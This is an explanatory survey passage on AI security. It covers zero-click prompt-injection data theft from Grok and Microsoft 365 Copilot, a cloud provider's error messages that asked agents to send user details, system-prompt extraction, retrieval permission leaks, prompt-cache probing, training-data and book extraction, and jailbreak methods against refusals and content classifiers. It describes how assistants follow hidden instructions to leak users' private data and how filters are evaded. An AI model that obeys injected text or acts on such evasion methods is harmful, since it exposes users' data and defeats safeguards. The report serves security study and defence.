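Two days after that disclosure, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) described an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted text, the key and instructions for decrypting it. A filter that scans the page can't read the encrypted text because it doesn't run decryption programs, but Grok can run them in its *sandbox*, an isolated environment for executing code. The attacker's instructions then appear as the output of a program that Grok ran, and Adversa found that Grok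 treats such output as more trustworthy than text from a web page. The decrypted instructions make Grok put the user's name, rough location, subscription level and all the user's prompts in the conversation into a web address and open it.

The private data in Adversa's demonstration was the user's conversation with Grok about health, so Grok did not need access to a mailbox. An ordinary chatbot that can browse the web therefore meets all three of Willison's conditions once its user has told it something private.

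Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa sells software that blocks attacks of this kind, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data at publication. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a similar, earlier problem, in which a planted image made Grok leak users' chat messages and internet addresses. Three volunteers reproduced that leak at the first attempt, but xAI closed the report and said the flaw had no practical impact.

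### ReLeak, December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, the research team at the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. As with EchoLeak, a malicious email sits unread in the inbox until an ordinary request makes Copilot retrieve it. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox, but the block failed.

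Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image request reached the attacker's server through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, much as EchoLeak's had gone through Teams before Microsoft closed that route in 2025. A list of approved servers works only if none of them forwards requests to servers that aren't on the list. A company that approves all its own services has to check each one for such forwarding, and check again whenever one changes.

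Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no customers affected. But *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since they exposed a similar flaw.

Closing a route is still worthwhile because it forces an attacker to find another. But the model follows injected instructions as readily as before, so an attacker can use any route that remains open. Ars Technica compares the industry's approach to putting a safety rail around a dangerous bend when the engineers should have banked the road.

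### Few recorded thefts

Researchers found these flaws and demonstrated them in tests, but nobody has shown that criminals used any of them to steal data. Public reports often blur the difference between tests and real attacks. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign", a word that usually refers to attacks on real victims. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an incident monitor entry, describes the use of Grok as "directly linked to harm", though the entry is about Adversa's demonstration.

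The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has the largest count of incidents. Its 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, as the previous editions did. Those editions relied on experts' judgement. For the 2026 list, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The experts' vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and the incident data one quarter.

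Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Its first place depends on the vote, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the voters are right. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or software act on, ranked near the top in the incident data, but voters put it near the bottom.

OWASP attributes the low count to effective defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes the report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates a risk that companies already spend a lot of money to contain. The falling success rates against the newest models fit this explanation. The cases above fit it less well, since the EchoLeak researchers got past three defences in a row. But researchers seldom publish attacks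 that fail, so a handful of published successes can't show how often defences work.

The rival explanation is that experts overrate the danger. Working attacks have been public since 2023, and some flaws stayed open for months after researchers found them. Grok's flaw was still open when Adversa described it publicly. If stealing data through AI assistants were easy and profitable, we would expect some confirmed victims by now. Criminals may find it easier to trick people into giving up their passwords, which doesn't depend on how a particular model reacts to particular wording.

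Some of the shortfall may also come from how OWASP's sources record incidents. Vulnerability databases list flaws, so EchoLeak would be a single entry however many victims it had. It could also belong in any of three OWASP categories, because prompt injection caused the leak, the leak disclosed sensitive information, and the data left through an app that loads images automatically, which OWASP now covers under improper output handling. Some findings may never reach a database. Adversa used the same encryption method to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, but did not report this to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

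Some people outside research do use prompt injection, or something close to it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for it. Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026) mentions in passing that malicious actors tricked Meta's AI support assistant in June 2026 into giving them access to some of the largest Instagram accounts. If that report is right, real attackers have already gained something valuable from an AI assistant, though apparently by dealing with it directly rather than through planted text.

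The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's AI agent was querying Alibaba's cloud service through the company's official tool when the queries began to fail. Some of the error responses contained a long text written for the agent, with a request to send four things to a specified destination: the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions. The queries needed none of this information.

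Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts, called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. The developer sent nothing, there is no sign that any agent complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data. A list of trusted senders would not have protected anyone, because the text came from the company whose service the developer was using.

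Figures on blocked attempts would help to decide between the two explanations. Filters at large providers should be stopping many injections that try to steal data if strong defences keep the count low, but few, apart from researchers' own tests, if criminals have little interest. Comparing well-defended systems with poorly defended ones that hold equally valuable data would also help. If OWASP's explanation is right, thefts should be concentrated in the poorly defended group, for example among small firms that connect a home-made agent to their mail. If the danger is overrated, thefts should be rare in that group too.

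Both tests would miss thefts that nobody notices, and these attacks leave few traces. EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention the email, and CoSnitch's web requests looked like normal traffic. To detect such thefts, a company could put a different false login in each of many mailboxes, only half of which an AI assistant can read. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these logins, so any attempt to sign in with one means that someone has taken it. If the stolen logins came mostly from the mailboxes with an assistant, they probably leaked through the assistant.

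## How questions alone draw out hidden context and training data

A chatbot with no tools can still leak data in its answers to users, which may contain text from the context window or text the model memorised in training. In some systems, response times have also revealed something about another user's request.

### Recovering a system prompt

The system prompt and the user's question are in the same sequence of text, so the model can repeat either. An attacker can ask for the prompt directly, ask for a translation or summary of everything before the question, or send a string that a program has optimised to cause a leak. Models sometimes output a plausible but false prompt, so a careful attacker asks several times and trusts the parts that stay the same.

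In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to extract hidden prompts from 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They took their questions from public collections of attacks and sent each one ten times. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten answers agreed in content and two researchers independently accepted it. They found leaks in 1,064 applications, or 89 per cent, and the lowest rate on any platform was 81 per cent.

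About 52 per cent of the applications that leaked their prompts had an instruction not to reveal them. That figure alone doesn't show that such instructions are useless, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had one. But even if all 136 did, about 553 of the 689 applications with the instruction leaked, so the true rate is at least about 80 per cent.

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason inside three small open models. A model computes each new token from a weighted combination of the earlier ones, and researchers call the weights *attention*. From the first token of the answer onwards, the defensive instruction received a smaller share of the attention in successful attacks than in failed ones, and the attacker's question received a larger share. The question starts with a slight advantage because the model is replying to it, and the next step of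 the calculation, which is exponential, makes that advantage large.

This is a correlation, so the researchers also built a defence, AREA, which adds trained vectors after the instruction to pull attention back to it. AREA stopped leaks about as well as the best existing methods. But its training also rewarded refusals directly, so its success doesn't prove that attention was the cause.

The other defences they tested either leaked or made the application worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, four methods that add protective text to the prompt had leak scores of 5.6 to 7.1 on a scale of 1 to 10, with answer quality above 7. Two methods replace the written prompt with learned vectors, which have no wording to repeat. They cut the leak score to 1.1, but answer quality fell to 4.4 and 5.3. AREA's usability was on average a third better than theirs.

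### Why secrets and access rules don't belong in a prompt

Every leaked prompt in the study revealed how the application worked, which is enough to copy it. About 5 per cent also described internal workflows, 2.9 per cent contained personal details of the developer, such as a home address, and 1.6 per cent, or about 17 applications, contained credentials. One popular travel planner had its key for the mapping service Amap in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account.

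The model never needed that key. It only has to output a tool call for a route, and the software that carries out the call can add the key afterwards, outside the context window.

Extracting a prompt can also help people get around its access rules. Suppose the email assistant's prompt says to discuss salaries only with managers. The model has to identify managers from what people type, so anyone who extracts the rule learns what to claim. The software can check who has logged in and enforce the rule without relying on the model. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, where a leaked prompt could lead attackers to a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses, which they could use to reach configuration files.

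If an operator keeps keys and rules outside the prompt, a leak reveals only the prompt's wording, which may still have commercial value. Platforms disagree about how serious such leaks are. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's published policy is that problems of this type don't fit a bug bounty programme because nobody can fix them one at a time.

### Documents the asker may not open

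Many assistants use *retrieval* to answer from a company's own files. Software splits the files into passages and indexes them for search. When somebody asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the context window. The model then uses them to write its answer.

The indexing software has to read every file, so the company gives it an account with wide permissions. If searches run under the same account, they can return files that the person searching isn't allowed to open. That happened when the junior employee's question about pay brought up the directors' salaries. The system checked that the application could read the file without checking whether she was allowed to read it.

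The remedy is to pass the employee's identity to the search and, before the model runs, discard every passage she couldn't open herself. Once a passage is in the context window, only the model's tendency to follow instructions keeps it out of the answer. The index also has to keep up with permission changes. If the company restricts a file on Monday and the index copies permissions on Sundays, the file stays exposed for most of a week. A public help bot, which has no logins, should have nothing in its index that the company wouldn't publish. Of the leaked prompts that Yang and colleagues collected, 4.7 per cent exposed material from the application's knowledge base, some of it private documents.

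A model can leak information from a restricted file without quoting any of it. Suppose the assistant won't state anyone's salary but will give a team's average. Five people earn £40,000 on average. One of them leaves, and the average of the remaining four is £38,000. A user who asks for both averages can work out that the person who left earned 5 × 40,000 − 4 × 38,000 = £48,000, even though each answer looks harmless on its own.

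### What a fast answer reveals

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can start to answer. To avoid repeating that work, providers store the intermediate results in a *prompt cache*. When a later request begins with exactly the same text, the software reuses them and the first token arrives sooner. If all of a provider's customers share one cache, someone who sends a prompt and gets an unusually fast response can infer that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

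In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt that matched the first 95 per cent of it, and the researchers timed the response. They repeated this 250 times and compared the times with those for completely new prompts. Eight providers were caching prompts, and seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all users of at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

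Even with a shared cache, the attacker can only confirm a guess. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time but failed, because they couldn't reliably detect when one more token matched, and one wrong token spoils the rest of the recovery. Repeating a measurement helps little, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache. The researchers thought an attack might be more practical on a known form with a short blank for personal details, where there are fewer possibilities to try.

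The large providers now keep customers' caches apart. OpenAI doesn't share them between organisations, Microsoft doesn't share them between Azure subscriptions, and Google Cloud keeps caches for Claude models within one customer project. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, organisations never share a cache, and on most platforms workspaces within an organisation don't either. Anthropic's system also stores results only at set points in the prompt, as OpenAI's does for its newer models. An attacker would have to guess everything up to such a point correctly, which makes a token-by-token search even less promising.

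These boundaries don't help when many strangers reach the provider through one account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many providers under its own credentials. Between November and December 2025, he sent requests to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, first directly and then through the gateway. Separate accounts never shared a cache when he sent requests directly, but they did at all three providers when he used OpenRouter. With Groq, every probe by a second user hit text that the first had sent, and with OpenAI 4.8 per cent did. Often he didn't need to time the responses, because some providers' responses include the number of tokens that came from the cache. The sharing stopped when each user supplied their own provider credentials.

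Fahey warns that attackers could reconstruct other users' prompts this way and credits Gu and colleagues with showing that it is feasible, but they reported that it was not. His experiment shows only that one user can check whether another has sent a particular text. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply to his invitation to view it.

Any company that serves its own customers from a single account is in the same position as the gateway. On its newer models, OpenAI lets such a company give each customer a separate cache key and recommends doing so, partly to prevent "cache-hit probing across users".

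### Why models memorise some text

Training adjusts a model so that each next token of the training text becomes a little more probable. A passage that appears in a thousand documents gets a thousand such adjustments. The model can predict most text well by learning general patterns such as grammar, but no general pattern predicts a stranger's phone number, so the model can make those digits probable only by storing them. Storing them is easier if the words before the number are distinctive, because a common phrase has many possible continuations and an unusual one may have only one.

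*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that memorisation rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size and of the number of copies of a text in the training data. Prompting with a longer stretch of the original text also recovers more.

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and ranked the results by how likely they were to be memorised. Among the top results they found passages from the training data, including personal information. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues also extracted training data from ChatGPT, although chat models had seemed safer because they answer questions instead of simply continuing the text they receive. They asked ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever, and after a while it output training text instead, in one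 case slightly over 4,000 characters of it.

### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

In the usual test, a tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. If the model produces the next 50 exactly, the tester counts the passage as extracted. An exact match of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, is extremely unlikely unless the model has memorised the text.

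In its simplest form, the test gives the model one try and takes the most probable token at each step. Most endpoints choose tokens partly at random, however, and an attacker can ask again. Probabilistic measures therefore ask how likely the model is to produce the passage at least once in *n* tries. The chance for a single try is the product of the 50 token probabilities,

*q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀,

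and the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is again 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Unlike with repeated injections, the formula is exact here, since every try draws from the same probabilities.

Suppose the company has trained the email assistant's model on old letters. Someone has the first half of two of these letters and wants the second halves, which each include a home address. In letter A, the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent. In letter B, it gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 99 per cent, but it gives the remaining one 45 per cent and a wrong token 55 per cent.

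| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| One try, most probable token each time | Extracted | Not extracted |
| Chance in one random try | 0.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance in 10 random tries | 5% | 96% |
| Chance in 100 random tries | 40% | Almost 100% |

The one-try test misses letter B because a wrong token ranks highest at a single position, yet anyone who asks ten times will very probably see the address. The test does flag letter A, which is much harder to get from an endpoint that samples at random. A company that ran only this test would therefore worry about the letter that is less likely to leak.

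Neither measure fully describes the attacker's position, because the tester already knows the right answer, while the attacker has ten different endings to letter B and has to work out which is genuine.

### Whole books from commercial models

These tests usually use short passages, but some models have memorised much more. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract entire books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright. An open model was already known to have memorised most of the thirteen.

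In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak on them that sends randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000, until one works. If the answer roughly matched the book's text, they moved to the second phase and repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book, until it refused, reached the end or used up the budget.

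They then measured how much of the book had come out, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
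| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other attempts, across all the models, recovered 10 per cent or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

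The table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each. GPT-4.1's low score reflects its refusals, which began at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more text from it when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. Output filters existed but didn't prevent extraction. Claude, for instance, began to refuse when it wrote 1,000 tokens at a time, but stopped refusing when the researchers limited each answer to 250.

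All four models are now old, and a copy of the book costs much less than $120. But the study shows how much a model can store and still reveal after safety training. A private email may not be as exposed, because famous novels are all over the internet, in full and in quotation, while most emails appear in training data once or not at all.

### Confusing the model

Nobody knew why endless repetition made a model output training text. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, found a clue in the model's uncertainty, which they measured as entropy,

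*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and 10 bits when 1,024 tokens are equally likely. In Llama 2 70B, a sustained rise in entropy came before the memorised text. When the model just kept repeating or drifted into nonsense, the rise was smaller or shorter.

They then searched for meaningless strings of tokens that keep entropy high, and gave the model 500 of them. The output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text in 22.2 per cent of cases, compared with 10.8 per cent for random strings and 0.2 per cent for the repetition trick.

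Training data was harder to extract from models with safety training. The researchers first had to weaken the safety training by retraining the models on questions paired with the wrong answers. Llama 3 Instruct 70B then gave exact matches in 6.0 per cent of cases. The paper's more prominent figure, 18.8 per cent, includes matches in which up to 10 of the 50 tokens differ.

An outsider can't run this attack on an ordinary endpoint because the search needs access to the model's internals. The attacker also can't choose what the model outputs. One of the memorised passages in the paper is Psalm 23, a public text. The method is more useful to a developer who wants to check what a model has memorised before releasing it.

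### Personal data in other languages

Nazare and colleagues tested whether translation protects specific personal details. They took email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles from an English web collection and gave seven open models the 200 tokens before each one. They then translated those tokens into French, German, Italian and Spanish and tried again. Searches for a sample of the translations found none online, so the models had probably never seen the translated text.

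Llama 3.2 3B correctly completed 548 of 9,005 Twitter handles from the English text and 501 from its Italian translation. Its correct phone numbers fell from 388 of 3,000 to 103. GPT-J 6B, trained mostly on English, dropped more sharply, from 495 phone numbers to 16. A developer who tests or cleans a multilingual model only in English will therefore underestimate what it can leak. Some of the correct handles and email addresses may be guesses rather than memorized data, since people often build them from their names. Phone numbers are harder to guess, and correct completions of them fell the most in Italian.

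Exact wording mattered more than language. When the researchers paraphrased the English passages, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. When the paraphrase was in another language, they produced about a tenth as many. So an attacker who knows only that someone's address is in the training data is unlikely to extract it. The risk is greater if the attacker has the rest of the document word for word.

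Courts and regulators publish records with personal details blacked out. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) tested whether diffusion language models could restore such details. These models can fill gaps anywhere in a text because they don't have to write from left to right. Wang and Asokan trained them on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, then gave them passages with the email addresses removed. LLaDA-8B restored 40.5 per cent of the addresses. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, restored 35.9 per cent using only the text before the gap, and did better when the attacker also used the text after the gap to rank the guesses.

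The models had trained on those emails five times, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single message in a huge training set. They are more realistic for a company that trains a model on its own correspondence. If the company later has to release redacted copies of it, anyone with access to the model may be able to fill in some of the redacted text.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the text and checks whether the model predicts it better than comparable texts that were not in the training data. The result is a yes-or-no answer, which is often uncertain.

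Extraction reveals more than membership inference because the attacker obtains text they didn't have. It also shows that the text was in the training data, since, as Ahmed and colleagues argue, a model can't reproduce a long and unusual passage it wasn't trained on. But membership doesn't guarantee extraction, because a model may predict a letter from its training data slightly better than it otherwise would and still be unable to reproduce one sentence of it.

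Confirming that a record was in a model's training data can do harm even if the model reveals nothing else. If an addiction clinic has trained a model on its patients' letters, confirming that a letter was in the training data reveals that its writer was a patient. But when few of the tested records were in the training data, many of the positive results can be wrong. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 letters, of which 10 were in the training data, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Even if the test catches all 10, it also flags about 50 others, so about five out of six flagged letters were not in the training data.

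### What a filter or a reviewer could recognise

An output filter needs something to compare the answer with, and for some of these leaks there is nothing.

| Leak | What a filter could check | What a reviewer can't see in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Overlap with the prompt, which the operator has | Little, if the reviewer has read the prompt |
| API key | The usual formats of keys | Whether the key still works |
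| Retrieved document | The file's permissions and the asker's identity | Whether this person may read it |
| Another user's cached prompt | Nothing, because the leak is in the timing | The whole leak |
| Published book | Overlap with an index of published text | Whether an unfamiliar passage is a copy |
| Personal details | The shape of an address or phone number | Whether they are real, and whose they are |

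Even system prompt leaks, the easiest case, are hard to filter in practice. A filter that looks for exact overlap misses translations and summaries of the prompt. PromptKeeper, a subtler filter that Yang and colleagues tested, uses statistics to detect answers that draw on the prompt. On Llama 2 it cut the leak score to 2.6, but answer quality fell to 4.0 out of 10. The filter often mistook an application's ordinary answers for leaks because they also depend on the prompt and vary a good deal.

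Personal details are hard to filter because models invent so many of them. When Nazare and colleagues prompted GPT-J in French, 1,547 of its answers contained a phone number, and 18 of those numbers were correct. A filter that blocked every phone number would have stopped all 18 leaks, but it would also have blocked 1,529 answers that revealed nothing from the passages. A reviewer reading the same answers could not pick out the 18, because memorised and invented numbers look alike.

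A leaked private record is even harder for a reviewer to recognize when it contains no number or address. A fluent paragraph about a woman's illness and her quarrel with her employer could be fiction, or it could be a letter she once wrote. She would know at once, and her doctor might, but the reviewer is almost certainly someone else. A company that trained the model on its own correspondence could use software to search those letters for matching passages and show the reviewer the original. A company that rents its model usually can't, because the developer doesn't give it the training data.

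## How crafted inputs get past refusals and content filters

A filter can't distinguish a leaked private letter from any other letter. Filtering is easier when the content is dangerous whoever receives it, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, because software can often recognise such content from the text alone. Developers train the model to refuse to produce it, and some also run separate classifiers on the user's messages and the model's answers.

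### What each layer works from

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful and harmless requests and adjusts the model until it is likely to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. The model can use the whole context window and what it learned in training to infer a request's purpose. But training only makes a refusal probable, and if a request differs enough from the training examples, the model may be more likely to answer than refuse.

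Some models now give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives an example of OpenAI's approach, where the model answers a question about building explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. So researchers can no longer count a jailbreak as successful just because the answer opens with something like "Sure".

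A content classifier doesn't carry out the user's request, so a story that gets the chatbot to comply won't necessarily affect the classifier. However, the classifier is often smaller than the model it protects and may fail to decode text that the larger model understands. It may also check only the prompt or only the response.

| Layer | What it reads | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The whole context window | Requests that make an answer more probable than a refusal |
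| Input classifier | The user's messages | Harmful requests in disguise or in pieces |
| Output classifier | The answer | Answers in code, or harmful only in light of the question |

Both layers can also block harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful ones. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

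### Four weaknesses that jailbreaks use

Developers train a model to follow instructions and stay in character, but also to refuse harmful requests. Some jailbreaks make these *competing objectives* conflict, so the model can refuse only by dropping a role or leaving a document unfinished. For example, an attacker can present a made-up technical book with a gap where the forbidden information belongs.

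Other jailbreaks disguise the request by writing it in a cipher or a rare language, or by putting the text in a picture. The model learned to read many such forms from its original training data, which is far broader than the set of requests it learned to refuse. It may therefore understand a disguised request but fail to refuse it.

A user can also split a request across turns, either by starting with a harmless question and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps, or by asking for the parts of a task separately. A check that covers only the latest message may not flag any of these messages.

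Automated search needs no theory of why a model fails. Software tries many versions of a request and keeps what works, as in the extraction of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1. In a method called PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models' resistance to three kinds of attack from 0 to 100, where 100 is best:

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Ciphers | Automated search (PAIR) |
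|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |

All of these models have successors. Developers had largely dealt with known jailbreaks and ciphers by the time of Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, but a search that adapts to the model's replies still broke both models most of the time.

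Attackers usually combine several techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), sorts publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it with, for example, a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 disguise the text, and 6 follow up on the model's first answer. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 the researchers tested four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 composed by experts. They called a jailbreak *universal* if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

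| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The experts did best in the same areas as the random search, but with far fewer wasted attempts, and they found no new kinds of weakness. The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, the method that did best in *aiXamine*'s results, so the zeros don't cover those attacks.

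### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic content filter built from a list of plain-language rules, called a constitution. This is separate from the constitution that governs Claude's general behaviour. One version permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds, and software translates and paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples, along with harmless text to reduce false alarms. To cover a new danger, the company changes the rules and generates new examples.

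Users see each word as the model produces it, so the output classifier estimates after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer.

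The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions, and nine got more than six. The best attacks mostly reworded the questions to sound innocent or produced very long answers that scored points through their length, so some of them exploited the grading more than they evaded the classifiers. One report appeared to succeed completely only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

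This prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic, making it impractical to deploy. Anthropic then built an improved version to block chemical weapons content and tested it with automated attacks. With trained refusals alone, 86 per cent of the jailbreaks succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut this to under 5 per cent. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased computation by 23.7 per cent. The paper's abstract gives all these results together, but it was the prototype, not the improved version, that withstood 3,000 hours of human attack.

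Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defence on a sample of the participants' prompts. The attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against a model without safety training, 14 per cent with trained refusals, 2 per cent when an input classifier was added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. The sample understates the value of refusal training, because the participants wrote these prompts to get past refusals as well as classifiers, and so included few of the blunt requests that refusals are good at stopping.

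### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways past that design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble them, so the input classifier never received the question in one piece. An attacker could also have the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so the answer's meaning was hard for a classifier to detect without the question.

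Anthropic therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. It took 50 per cent more compute to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and sends about a tenth to the exchange classifier. This first classifier can tolerate many false alarms, because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

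The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token, and the probe reuses them. It estimates the probability of harm as

*p* = σ(*w* · *ψ* + *b*),

where *ψ* is the list of internal numbers, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. On one open model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't stop an answer. When the score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores. The two make different mistakes, and in Anthropic's tests the combination caught more jailbreaks than either alone.

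Paid participants tried to jailbreak each version, this time with eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got useful answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
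| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system clearly uses much less compute, but it is less certain that it is more secure. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent.

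In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage system either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

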